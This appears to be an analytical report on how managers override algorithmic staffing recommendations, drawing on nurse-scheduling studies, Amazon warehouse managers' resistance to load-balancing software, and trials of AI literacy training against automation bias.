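Managers' overrides are easier to evaluate in staffing than in many other decisions, because the company often learns afterwards how much work there was. It can then compare both the software's recommendation and the manager's number with actual demand. Suppose the software recommends 8 nurses, the manager schedules 10 and the shift needs 9. Both numbers were off by one. If a missing nurse costs three times as much as a surplus one, the software's error would have cost 3 units and the manager's cost 1, so the override saved 2.

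A hospital could find out whether a manager's overrides help by adding up such savings and losses over several months, counting every override. In the earlier example, the hospital would know how far off the tool would have been on the days that managers A and B overrode it.

Bianchi and Brière (2024) made a similar comparison among people who received automated advice on when to rebalance their savings, and could measure what those people gained or lost by deciding for themselves. Keeping the decision cost the investors very little, according to *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*. The comparison works because one person's decision to rebalance hardly affects market returns.

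Staffing decisions can affect a company's recorded demand. Suppose 150 customers want to pay between five and six o'clock, and each cashier can serve 20. The tool recommends six cashiers, and the manager follows it. The tills record 120 sales, because 30 people give up and leave. The recommendation looks exactly right when scored against sales, but counting customers at the door would show that the shop needed eight cashiers. A hospital ward has less of this problem with patients it has already admitted, but it may admit fewer new ones when it is short of nurses, which makes a low recommendation look better than it was.

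The hospital can also score an override wrongly if its rule for converting actual care minutes into a number of nurses ignores breaks, because it will then mark down a manager who added a nurse to cover them. The scores also leave out shifts on which a manager should have overridden the tool but didn't, unless she recorded her own staffing number before seeing the recommendation.

Random assignment avoids most of these problems because it compares results directly, but the trial would have to be very large. Griffiths and colleagues' data imply that having one nurse fewer raises missed care from 5% to 5.7% of shifts. A trial would need more than 15,000 disputed shifts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. If managers disputed 14% of recommendations, a ward with three shifts a day would produce about 150 disputed shifts a year, so the trial would need roughly 200 wards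 for a year. It would also need a rule to protect patients whenever the lower staffing level looked unsafe.

Wards that share staff would make the effect even harder to detect. If a ward that follows the tool runs short and borrows a nurse from one that overrode it, the two will have similar results, even though the override supplied the nurse. Raji and Liu's work on trial design suggests that managers might also behave differently if they knew the hospital would ignore half their overrides. Some might stop correcting the software, while others might ask for three extra nurses in the hope of getting one. For most hospitals, scoring both numbers is a more practical way to start. A retailer with hundreds of stores and daily sales figures could run the experiment more easily.

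### What managers add, and what they get wrong

The override rate is a poor guide to whether overrides help. People overrode about half the recommendations both at Belk, where gross profit rose, and at the car-parts retailer, where following the overrides reduced profit. The size of a change is not a reliable guide either. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite one study in which only small departures from a recommendation helped, and another in which only large ones did.

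Uncertainty is a better guide to when overrides help, but the evidence seems to conflict. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, using data from a large retailer, reports that managers can improve forecasts when the model has little history or conditions are very uncertain. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* reports that managers' overrides improved stocking decisions for car parts with volatile demand. The two may describe the same research, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

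Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, found nearly the opposite. They studied demand forecasts for about 1,888 products that a multinational supplier sold to a large Chinese online retailer. People took part in every step of some forecasts and only the main steps of others, while the rest involved no people once the system was running. The researchers matched products on price, turnover, segment and category to compare similar ones. Human involvement helped most in long-term forecasts with low uncertainty and was least likely to help in short-term forecasts with high uncertainty.

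The findings may differ because overrides help when managers have information the software lacks, but not when nobody has the information. A merchant can call a supplier about a new car part, but can't find out exactly how many people will buy shampoo online tomorrow. In staffing, a manager may know the opening date of a clinic next month when the software doesn't have it. The number of emergency patients tomorrow night is uncertain even to the manager, and if she changes the forecast because it feels low, she will usually add error. The studies did not test this explanation, and matching can't remove differences between products that the researchers didn't measure.

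Even when managers' overrides add something, managers may not choose very precisely when to override. FM magazine reports that the odds of an override were 5.71% higher for parts with volatile demand than for parts with steady demand. If managers overrode 50% of the recommendations for steady parts, they would override about 51.4% for volatile ones. They would therefore override almost as often when demand was steady and the tool had plenty of information.

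Some overrides add error because managers consistently adjust in the same direction. In the auto-replenishment experiment, managers delayed orders the algorithm recommended, rushed to place orders it didn't, and increased the quantities when they followed its advice. Amazon's warehouse managers, who added staff hours against an algorithm's advice, may have had a similar habit. If the software already includes a safety margin, a manager who always adds staff is paying for a second one.

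Other overrides go in the right direction but too far. According to Walton College, demand planners reduce forecasts that are too high and increase those that are too low, but they react more strongly when the error comes from an AI system. For example, if the software has been forecasting one nurse too few and the manager adds three, her rota has two nurses too many, a larger error than the software's.

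Experience can mislead managers in a different way. In a 2023 field study of ride-sharing by Liu and others, summarised in the special-issue introduction, drivers were less likely to follow advice on where to go when it conflicted with their own past experience or with what other drivers were doing. The platform probably had records of past trips, so a driver's memory of them may have added nothing. Likewise, if the software has last winter's data, a ward manager would do better to ask what has changed since then than to rely on her memory of that winter.

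Loan decisions provide an example of more selective overriding. Wang and colleagues (2025) had people and an algorithm evaluate loan applications together, varying how much information the people received and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* reports that together they did better than either alone in all four combinations. The benefit was larger when people used inconsistencies in the algorithm's output as a reason to override it. Without any private information, a staffing manager could look for similar inconsistencies, such as a recommendation for fewer nurses on a day when the software predicts more patients than usual.

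*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports that discretion can harm performance when managers face pressure from stakeholders or have goals that differ from the company's. A store manager whose bonus depends on sales but not on labor costs has a reason to add staff even when the forecast is good. She may also worry that if she never overrides the software, head office will question whether it needs her. In hiring, discretion can either counteract or reinforce an algorithm's biases, according to Schechtman and colleagues' summary of work by Hoffman and others.

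When overrides follow a pattern, a company can sometimes improve the software instead of trying to change the managers. Sun and colleagues studied this possibility in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (2022), a large field experiment in warehouse operations. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite a 2019 version as one of several cases in which researchers learned why users departed from an algorithm and then improved the algorithm. If a ward manager adds a nurse every Friday because the pharmacy closes early and discharges take longer, the developers can add the pharmacy's hours to the model. She would then make fewer routine corrections and have more time for exceptions, such as a surgeon telling her that the operating list will run late.

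## What nurse schedulers and warehouse managers say and do

An override record can show that a manager added a nurse to a late shift, but it seldom shows why. Interviews and internal messages can supply the reason. Researchers in Germany, Switzerland and Taiwan have asked nurses and ward managers about scheduling software, and reporters have described messages from Amazon managers who wanted their warehouses' staffing software switched off. Unlike most research on automated advice, this evidence is specifically about staffing.

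### Uncertain forecasts on a ward manager's screen

In October 2026, Rollwagen and colleagues reported a test of their nurse-scheduling prototype with 16 staff at a German hospital. Twelve were ward managers or their assistants, and the other four were registered nurses with less scheduling experience. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses and said what they were thinking as they worked through five versions of the screen.

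Three versions showed forecasts of care demand and staff absence. The first drew each forecast as a single line. The second added a shaded band showing the range that should contain the actual figure 95% of the time. The third kept the band and let participants compare some of the previous month's forecasts with what had happened. With each version, the researchers asked about the late shifts over an 11-day period. The table gives average F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of the days participants named that were correct) and recall (the share of the correct days that they named), with 1 being a perfect score.

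| Days to identify | Line only | Line and band | Line, band and past forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rota needs changing | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Care demand is lowest | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Absence is highest | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Demand forecast is most certain | Not asked | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Absence forecast is least certain | Not asked | 0.31 | 0.50 |

Participants nearly always found the days when the rota needed changing, which the screen highlighted. They did much worse on questions about uncertainty, because they tended to look for the highest or lowest point of the band instead of its widest or narrowest part. People made this mistake even after reading a note on the screen explaining that a wider band meant a less certain forecast.

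A manager who misreads the forecast's uncertainty band may doubt the tool on the wrong days. Suppose the band runs from 4 to 8 nurses on Wednesday and from 8 to 9 on Saturday. Wednesday's forecast is far less certain because its band is wider, but a manager who looks for the highest point will doubt Saturday's instead. She might then put a nurse on standby for Saturday but not for Wednesday.

Seeing past forecasts may have helped a little. Participants found 75% of the least certain absence days when they could see past forecasts, compared with 44% when they could not. This was the only significant difference in about 15 comparisons, so it could easily be chance. Participants also always used the version with past forecasts last, when they had had the most practice.

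Participants were less confident in their decisions with the bands. On a 7-point scale, average confidence was 5.00 with the line only, 3.94 with the band and 4.44 with the band and past forecasts. Only the fall from 5.00 to 3.94 was statistically significant. Lower confidence can be appropriate, since a manager should be less sure of her decision when the forecast is uncertain. But people who misread the bands couldn't tell which decisions to doubt. The questions may also explain part of the fall, because only the versions with bands included the two hardest questions.

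People's confidence was not significantly related to how well they answered the three questions that came with every version, so a hospital can't assume that its most confident managers have understood the screen.

Even participants who broadly understood the bands weren't sure what to do with them. One said that knowing a forecast was uncertain was not much use to a shift planner, but also suggested planning a reserve for days when the absence forecast was uncertain. Nine participants wanted to know the reasons for a forecast, such as why the software predicted more absences on a particular date.

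### Explanations that didn't change decisions

The other two versions of the screen each showed six pieces of advice for participants to accept or decline, and one version added a short explanation to each piece. Participants accepted an average of 4.44 pieces without explanations and 4.50 with them. Their confidence was nearly the same, at 5.69 and 5.75. There is no sign of a large effect, but with so few participants, the study could have missed a modest one.

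The explanations may have had little effect because they contained little information. Each named the problem that the change would reduce most, for example "reduction of overstaffing". If the software forecasts a need for five nurses when the ward will need six, it may recommend removing the sixth and give this explanation. A manager would have to look at the forecast or the admissions list to notice the error.

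The explanations changed where participants looked. The advice took up 18.8% of a typical participant's viewing time without explanations and 23.7% with them, while the schedule's share fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Participants spent an average of about 162 seconds viewing the advice, the schedule and the list of rule violations, with or without explanations, so they seem to have read the explanations partly instead of studying the schedule.

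Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the explanations reassured people without giving them anything to evaluate. If so, the explanations could lead to automation bias, because a manager would have to look at the schedule to notice that a change leaves two new graduates alone on a night shift. But an explanation could also save time by showing her what to look for. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities because the researchers didn't classify any of the advice as right or wrong.

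For the same reason, an acceptance rate of about 75% could mean too much reliance or too little. If all six pieces of advice were good, participants rejected 1.5 too many on average. If only three were good, they accepted at least 1.5 too many. Participants may also have rejected some advice because the invented ward sometimes differed from their own in size or in rules such as the maximum number of consecutive working days.

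More confident participants accepted less advice. This fits the experiments in which people preferred their own judgment to anyone's advice. But participants rated their confidence after deciding, so turning down advice for a clear reason may have made them more confident.

Participants spoke much more positively about the explanations than their decisions would suggest. The researchers counted 32 positive comments on the explanations, 13 neutral and 4 negative, and several participants said the explanations made them more willing to act on the advice. Three participants had not noticed the explanations. By contrast, 5 of the 44 comments about the uncertainty bands were positive and 23 were negative.

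These counts are rough. Four researchers independently classified some of the interviews, but in two attempts their agreement scored between 0.42 and 0.62, below their own minimum of 0.67. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They then simplified the categories together, and at least two of them classified each remaining interview. One participant could also have made several of the positive comments.

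The researchers tested their own prototype, and four of the six work for XITASO, a company in Augsburg. The Bavarian economics ministry funded the project. Many results are unfavorable to the prototype, so the researchers' interest in it is less likely to have biased the findings.

### Explanations that settle complaints

*Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (Shia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes software that eight departments with 156 nurses at a hospital in Taiwan began using in July 2023. It writes the whole monthly schedule, whereas the German prototype suggests changes to a manager's draft. A machine learning model uses 18 facts about each nurse, including her fatigue, experience and recent overtime, to estimate how much work she can take on. The software then shows her how much each fact contributed to her assignment.

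Average scheduling time fell from 32 hours a month in the six months before the change to 6 hours in the six months after, and the error rate in the schedules fell from 18.3% to 4.8%. There was no comparison group, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed, but a drop of 26 hours is hard to explain without the software. The figures don't show how much of the time saved came from less typing and how much from less checking.

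In interviews, all 8 managers and 21 of 24 nurses described the explanations as a way to resolve conflicts. One manager reported fewer complaints about unfair schedules because she could show the explanation to anyone who questioned an assignment. Using the explanation this way defends the schedule but does not check it, and it may end the argument even when the nurse is right. Rollwagen and colleagues cite research in which explanations made an unfair system seem fairer.

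Shia and colleagues counted shifts to find out whether the schedules were fair. They report that nurses with less than three years' experience made up 27% of the staff but worked 42% of the night shifts before the change and 27% afterwards. But the published table lists 69 each of night shifts, weekend shifts, overtime shifts and runs of consecutive nights for these nurses before the change, and 49 of each afterwards. Four identical counts in both periods are so unlikely that the figures need checking before another hospital relies on them.

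About half of the nurses, 82 of 156, regularly viewed the explanations, and those who viewed them more often tended to be more satisfied (a correlation of 0.46). Shia and colleagues acknowledge that satisfied nurses may have been more inclined to look. They recorded only whether nurses opened the explanations, not whether they understood them. The German participants had trouble with the uncertainty bands, so nurses who opened the explanations may not have understood them either.

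By the third month, 94.9% of the nurses had adopted the software. This adoption rate is weak evidence of reliance, because a nurse who enters her preferences and reads her shifts is not deciding whether to follow a staffing recommendation. The managers were the ones who could change the schedules, and the main text does not report how many times they did.

### Why nurses want a person to have the final say

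Nurses had views on AI scheduling software before they had used it. For *Integrating Nurse Preferences Into AI-Based Scheduling Systems*, Renggli, Gerlach and colleagues (2025) held four focus groups in Switzerland in May and June 2024 with 21 nurses, supervisors and temporary staff. Thirteen saw potential for more efficient and fairer schedules, and eight were concerned about reliability and the loss of human oversight. *Exploring nurse perspectives on AI-based shift scheduling* (Gerlach, Renggli and colleagues, 2025) appears to report on the same groups, so the two articles shouldn't count as separate evidence. The participants volunteered after seeing a flyer, and people with strong feelings about their rota were probably more likely to volunteer.

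The Swiss participants expected the software to account for many details that a count of nurses leaves out, such as who must avoid late shifts on certain days, who works part-time and who is mentoring a colleague. Supervisors in home care wanted to avoid giving the same person all the complex cases. The German participants had similar concerns two years later. One pointed out that a nursing assistant and a registered nurse have different qualifications, and another wanted a person to look over the schedule because colleagues have so many wishes.

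Much of this information, such as a nurse's childcare on Tuesdays, is unavailable to the software only because nobody has entered it. Eight of the German participants said they would support working with AI if it could take preferences and fairness into account. In other cases, the manager has to make a judgment and defend it in person. If two nurses want Christmas off, one because she worked it last year and the other because her father is ill, recording both reasons does not settle who should get it.

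Some reasons for overriding a recommendation have nothing to do with its quality. One German participant worried that a personnel department could use optimised schedules to justify cutting staff. A manager with this fear would have a reason to keep a seventh nurse on the shift even if she believed the forecast that six were enough, because a run of calm shifts with six might lead the department to cut a post.

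Managers can also have a reason to accept recommendations they doubt. Swiss participants hoped the software would act as a neutral party and ease tension over who works which shift. A manager tired of these arguments may find it easier to tell a disappointed nurse that the software assigned her to Saturday night than to defend a decision of their own. An override record would not distinguish acceptance for this reason from trust in the software.

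Some of the German participants were cautious because they were responsible for patients and feared that a wrong recommendation could harm them or staff. One was not sceptical at all and said they trusted the system. Others became more comfortable during the session, and one felt more confident by the third version of the screen. But nobody in the study found out whether a recommendation had worked, so this confidence can only have come from getting used to the screen. In Taiwan, 19 of the 24 nurses interviewed described a similar growth in trust over several months, but they had at least worked the shifts the software assigned.

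Surveys reach more people but reveal less about their reasons. According to American Nurse, a journal of the American Nurses Association, 39% of nurses in a recent survey chose staffing and scheduling as an area where AI could help. Common concerns about AI included its accuracy, patient safety and the lack of human contact. A nurse who ticks "staffing/scheduling" might be thinking of a demand forecast, an app for swapping shifts or a quicker way to replace a sick colleague. The answer also doesn't predict whether the nurse would accept a recommendation to run a shift with five nurses instead of six.

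### Amazon managers who wanted the software switched off

Amazon's warehouse managers objected to software they had used. In June 2026, Business Insider reported on internal documents about a tool called Full Facility Load Balancing. It rechecks staffing about every three minutes and flags workers who could move from overstaffed stations to busier ones, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). The documents projected savings of nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year. Amazon called these numbers inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models.

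A second Business Insider report, in July, covered the managers' resistance. El HuffPost's Spanish account of it, *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico*, takes its title from a manager's plea to the engineers to switch the system off now and let him explain. Newmoney, a Greek business site, adds that the manager sent the message soon after the pilot began, and that a product manager replied within minutes that the team would temporarily turn off enforcement, meaning the controls that make managers follow the recommendations.

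The managers gave several reasons for resisting. Some said the software removed workers after a brief dip in the number of packages, although the work could pick up again minutes later. Others said it took people from critical areas, made it hard to reassign workers who were free, or left some with nothing to do while computer systems caught up with each other. One blamed the staffing changes for packages that had to circle the warehouse several times before anyone processed them.

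The complaint about brief dips is plausible, but whether it justifies an override depends on how long the dips last. In an invented example, a station that needs ten workers drops to needing eight, and walking to another station takes five minutes. Sending two workers away and bringing them back takes 20 minutes of their combined time. The manager is right to keep them if the dip lasts six minutes, because they would be idle for only 12 minutes between them, but wrong if it lasts an hour, when they would be idle for 120. She could send the engineers the same message in either case, so Amazon would have to check its package records to find out which kind of dip is more common.

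Another manager complained that the software could not tell workers apart. He asked whether it understood that Henry, who is 1.90 metres tall and weighs 113 kilos, was much better at chasing packages than Henrietta, who is 67, just over 1.50 metres tall and weighs less than 45 kilos. If he had watched both work, he had information that the software lacked. But his message mentions only age and size, so he may have been relying on a stereotype. Records of how fast each worked would help settle the question.

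Incentives may also have played a part. BGR reports that managers distrusted the recommendations particularly when these seemed to threaten their own area's productivity. The software balances staff across the whole building, but a manager may feel responsible for only one part. Suppose moving two workers from sorting to packing means that sorting handles 60 fewer packages an hour and packing handles 100 more. The sorting manager's figures would get worse, and she may refuse the move because she sincerely believes the software doesn't understand her area, even though the warehouse as a whole would gain.

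The messages are good evidence of what managers objected to at the time. The managers were writing to colleagues to get something fixed, not answering a researcher's questions, so they had less reason to try to sound sensible to an outsider. But they wanted to persuade the engineers, and would naturally have chosen their worst examples.

We can't tell from messages like these how often the software was wrong. A tool that checks staffing every three minutes makes 200 checks in a ten-hour shift. If three of them lead to bad moves, a manager may write three angry messages and none about the other 197. The software may also have made many more mistakes that nobody had time to report. Reporters also choose which leaked messages to publish, and a plea to switch the system off makes a better story than a quiet shift.

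Amazon's spokespeople told Business Insider that the messages reflected the experiences of a few managers, and that the documents were from an early stage and did not show how the system works now. They said the company was testing the technology at only a small number of American sites, where managers still made the final staffing decisions, and was using employees' suggestions to improve it.

The reply is consistent with the episode in which the team quickly turned enforcement off, but the internal plans suggest that managers will have less discretion. According to Newmoney, Amazon planned to extend the systems to dozens of sites in North America, track every departure from the recommendations and substantially reduce manual changes in 2026. A different Amazon tool already supports labour planning at more than 100 sorting centres. That tool is moving the organisation towards fully autonomous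 planning, according to an engineer's biography on AWS's *Amazon Supply Chain and Logistics* page.

### Whether a company must enforce recommendations to test them

In the internal documents, Amazon staff gave two arguments for enforcement. One was that good recommendations are necessary but not enough, because manual changes and old habits undermine even the best algorithms. The other was that nobody can meaningfully measure an algorithm's accuracy unless managers follow its recommendations.

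The argument about accuracy is partly right, since nobody sees what a rejected move would have done. But even without enforcement, Amazon can compare the forecast with the number of packages that reached the building, and check how often work picked up again soon after the software recommended taking people away. The figures for a single station depend partly on staffing at the stations before it, just as a shop's recorded sales depend partly on the shop's staffing.

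The argument about habits assumes that the algorithm is better than the managers, which should be tested. Some of the managers' reasons, such as the delay while computer systems caught up with each other, describe faults that engineers could fix. If Amazon recorded every override as resistance, it could lose the information it needs to fix them. Letting managers choose a reason from a short list would help, as long as the company checked some of the answers against its records.

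If Amazon enforced every recommendation, it also couldn't see how the managers' own decisions would have turned out. To compare those decisions with the recommendations, it would have to enforce them only on randomly chosen shifts, much as the car-parts retailer ignored its merchants' overrides only in randomly chosen stores.

Even then, the result would be misleading if managers could get enforcement switched off when a shift went badly. Suppose Amazon enforces the recommendations on 100 shifts, and managers persuade the engineers to stop on the 10 worst. If the analysts leave those 10 out, the software will look better than it is. To avoid this, they would have to count all 10 as shifts with enforcement, including the hours after enforcement stopped.

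## Do AI literacy courses improve reliance?

Employers can train supervisors to judge AI recommendations instead of enforcing the recommendations. AI literacy is knowledge of how AI systems work, where they fail and how to judge their output. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance* (2025) recommends teaching it to reduce over-reliance, and *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) argues that people with more AI literacy use AI just as much but check it more. The trials described here tested these claims on physicians, school pupils and people who classified images, and none involved staffing.

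### What a course could change on a ward

A course on how models work would teach a ward manager that a forecast comes from patterns in past records. This could help her recognise when she knows something the software doesn't. If a new clinic opened last month, she would know to ask whether the software has any data on it. But she couldn't learn the answer from a general course, because that depends on which records her hospital's software uses. If she guesses wrong, she might add two nurses for late surgery that the forecast already includes. Facts about chatbots would help her even less, since the software that forecasts demand on her ward may not use a language model.

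Knowing where the software fails could change her decisions more directly. If the hospital tells her how large its errors usually are on ordinary days and in Christmas week, she can adjust how much weight she gives its recommendations. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that ordinary users may not know what a benchmark accuracy of 85% means for them, and suggests simpler summaries of how well a system is likely to perform. For staffing software, a summary could be "off by one nurse on most weekdays". The hospital has to measure the errors first, and measure them again when the developers update the software.

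A checking procedure could catch errors that nobody has warned the supervisor about. She could write down her own number before looking at the recommendation, compare the forecast with the admissions list, and make sure that someone on each night shift can look after a patient on a ventilator. But at three minutes per shift, checking a month of 90 shifts would take four and a half hours. If she knew where the tool tends to fail, she could do the full check only on perhaps 15 unusual shifts, which would take 45 minutes, but she would miss errors on the other 75.

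Most of the courses that researchers have tested mix these kinds of teaching, so the results rarely show which part made the difference.

### Physicians who had already taken a course

The physicians mentioned earlier who had taken a 20-hour course on AI were in a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 2025). The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's output critically.

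The 44 physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult diagnostic suggestions from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual sources. Half of the physicians received suggestions without errors. For the other half, the researchers deliberately added errors to the suggestions for three of the six cases.

Physicians who received only error-free suggestions averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some faulty ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other group.

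These averages include the three cases for which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the faulty suggestions must have lowered scores on the other three by about 23 points to produce the unadjusted gap of 11.6. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a wrong suggestion may have been larger.

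Every physician had taken the course, so the trial shows that automation bias persisted after training, but not how the training affected it. Without the course, the difference between the groups might also have been 14 points, or it might have been 30. To measure the course's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to take it or not, then give some people in each group faulty suggestions. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial's protocol, describes a different purpose, which was to measure the extent and patterns of automation bias.

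The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so part of the difference could reflect how much the right suggestions helped. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial that ran in Pakistan from December 2024 to May 2025, allows a rough comparison. Researchers trained 60 physicians and then randomly gave some of them access to a language model. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model averaged 71.4% and those without it averaged 42.6%. If the physicians in the later trial would have scored near 42.6% on their own, even those who received faulty suggestions were better off with ChatGPT. This is uncertain, however, because the later trial's cases may have been easier.

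In the earlier trial, the language model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who used it. The physicians may have rejected good suggestions, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did, or asked the model poor questions. Either way, training did not enable them to get the full benefit of a good tool. It also did not protect the physicians in the later trial from a faulty tool.

Cusacovich and colleagues suggest that physicians' gains from language models may depend less on access to a model than on structured AI literacy training or a well-designed way of working with it. They cite a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning. The trained physicians in Pakistan, by contrast, gained 27.5 points after adjustment. Training may help people benefit from good advice, but the trials involved different physicians and cases, so the course is only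 one possible explanation for the difference.

More recent evidence suggests that people who have taken such courses can still benefit from cues about which suggestions to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, gave 72 AI-trained physicians suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained deliberate errors. Physicians who also saw cues about the suggestions' likely accuracy scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the suggestions alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

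### Trials that compare different instruction

Researchers need a control group to learn what a lesson achieves. They also have to measure responses to right and wrong advice separately, because a lesson that only makes people suspicious will lead them to reject more of both.

Early results seemed promising. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) describes two earlier studies. In a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin, a short text warning people that an AI model performs worse on unfamiliar data significantly reduced over-reliance. A similar warning for a ward manager would be that the staffing software is unreliable during an influenza outbreak. In a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel, a five-minute text on AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

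Chiang and Yin returned to the subject in 2022 with *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites that work as finding that AI literacy affects people's trust in AI systems and their reliance on them. Later trials show why such an effect is not necessarily an improvement.

#### A four-minute text

In October 2024, Puppart and Aru ran their own experiment with 36 final-year pupils at Estonian high schools. They randomly assigned 19 of them to read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely, which took about four minutes. The other 17 read only a brief general introduction to ChatGPT. All the pupils then worked through eight maths puzzles, each shown with an answer from ChatGPT, and decided whether to use that answer. Four of ChatGPT's answers were right and four were wrong.

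Pupils who had read the longer text accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. They also rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1%, a statistically significant difference. The text apparently made them more suspicious of ChatGPT in general without helping them recognise its mistakes.

Such suspicion does more harm when the tool is more accurate. In the experiment, where half of ChatGPT's answers were wrong, pupils with the longer text chose correctly whether to use an answer 57% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the others. If they behaved the same way with a tool that was right 90% of the time, they would choose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 77% for the others. This kind of lesson would therefore do more harm in a hospital with good staffing software than it did in the experiment.

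The experiment was too small to show that the text had no effect on over-reliance. Its averages are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 27 percentage points to an increase of about 13. The design may also have exaggerated the harm. Pupils who declined ChatGPT's answer had to choose from four other options. A pupil who wanted to solve the puzzle before deciding whether to accept that answer would count as rejecting good advice, and she couldn't go back to it.

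The pupils rejected a wrong answer 69 times but then found the right one only 22 times (32%), not much better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Ward managers could have a similar problem. A manager who rightly doubts a recommendation of five nurses still has to work out that the shift needs six, and a course that teaches her only to doubt the software won't help her do that.

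Taking more time did not clearly help either. Pupils who spent longer on the puzzles with wrong answers tended to accept fewer of those answers (a correlation of −0.41), but pupils who spent longer on the puzzles with right answers tended to reject more of them (0.35). These correlations suggest that telling supervisors to slow down could increase both good and bad overrides, although they don't prove that thinking longer caused the rejections.

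#### A two-hour workshop

A longer, two-hour workshop with practical exercises had more encouraging results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school, 76 of whom attended the workshop. The workshop explained how language models work and why fluent answers can be wrong. The pupils then practised predicting whether a prompt would produce a good answer, evaluating the chatbot's response and revising the prompt if necessary.

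Two days later, both groups used a chatbot to solve six science problems that the workshop had not covered. Each problem came with a suggested prompt that the pupils could use or replace. Half of the prompts left out important information, so the chatbot was likely to give a poor answer, but the pupils didn't know this.

Workshop pupils accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% among the other pupils. They accepted 74.4% of the good prompts, compared with 79.2%, but this difference was not significant. After accepting a poor prompt, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. Their final answers were also modestly better.

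The table compares the two trials. The last column gives the share of good suggestions that people accepted minus the share of bad ones they accepted. A larger difference means they were better at telling good suggestions from bad.

| Trial | Instruction | Good suggestions accepted | Bad suggestions accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | Brief introduction | 80.9% | 55.9% | 25.0 points |
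| Puppart and Aru | Text on AI literacy | 63.2% | 48.7% | 14.5 points |
| Clerc and colleagues | None | 79.2% | 66.7% | 12.5 points |
| Clerc and colleagues | Two-hour workshop | 74.4% | 51.5% | 22.9 points |

Pupils who read the Estonian text were worse than their comparison group at telling good suggestions from bad, while pupils who attended the French workshop were better than theirs. Both results are tentative. Clerc and colleagues tested whether the workshop affected poor prompts more than good ones, and the difference could have been due to chance.

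The French groups may also have differed from the start, because the school assigned whole classes according to the timetable. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. If they were less interested in the subject than their classmates, their absence would make the workshop look more effective than it was.

Rejecting a good staffing recommendation can also have more serious consequences than rejecting a good prompt. The manager may pay for a nurse she doesn't need, while the pupil only loses a minute writing another prompt. The follow-up questions are perhaps more relevant to staffing, because a manager who doubts a number could check what it is based on before changing it, if the software lets her.

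The workshop may have done better than the text because the French pupils practised what they had learned, while the Estonian pupils only read about it. But the workshop was also about thirty times as long, and its pupils were younger and had a different task.

#### Telling people to be sceptical

Telling people not to trust the tool too much is the simplest lesson, and it doesn't seem to work. Peters and Scharlau tested it in two experiments in which people classified images using advice from an AI system that got worse during the session. Calls for scepticism did not improve people's performance and tended to make it worse, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a summary from TRR 318, the German research centre behind the study.

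This would happen if the warnings led people to reject correct advice as readily as wrong advice. Chiang and Yin's warning may have done better because it told people when to be careful. For a ward manager, "check the forecast whenever a neighbouring ward is closed" is more useful than "remember that the software can be wrong", because it also tells her which recommendations she doesn't need to check.

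### Knowing about AI and judging it well

Puppart and Aru report that Horowitz and Kahn found that people who already knew more about AI tended to show less over-reliance and less under-reliance. This would be expected if knowledge improved calibration. But people who know a lot about AI may also have more education or more experience with computers, so teaching the same facts to a ward manager might not have the same effect.

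Puppart and Aru also cite a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues, who asked clinicians how familiar they were with machine learning. Those who answered "not at all familiar" were seven times more likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation than those who answered "extremely familiar". This shows only how much each group relied on the AI. If its recommendations were usually right, the clinicians who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning may have made more mistakes than those who said they were not.

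People who know more about AI can be worse at judging their own performance. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people who used ChatGPT generally overestimated how well they had done, and the more AI-literate participants did so the most.

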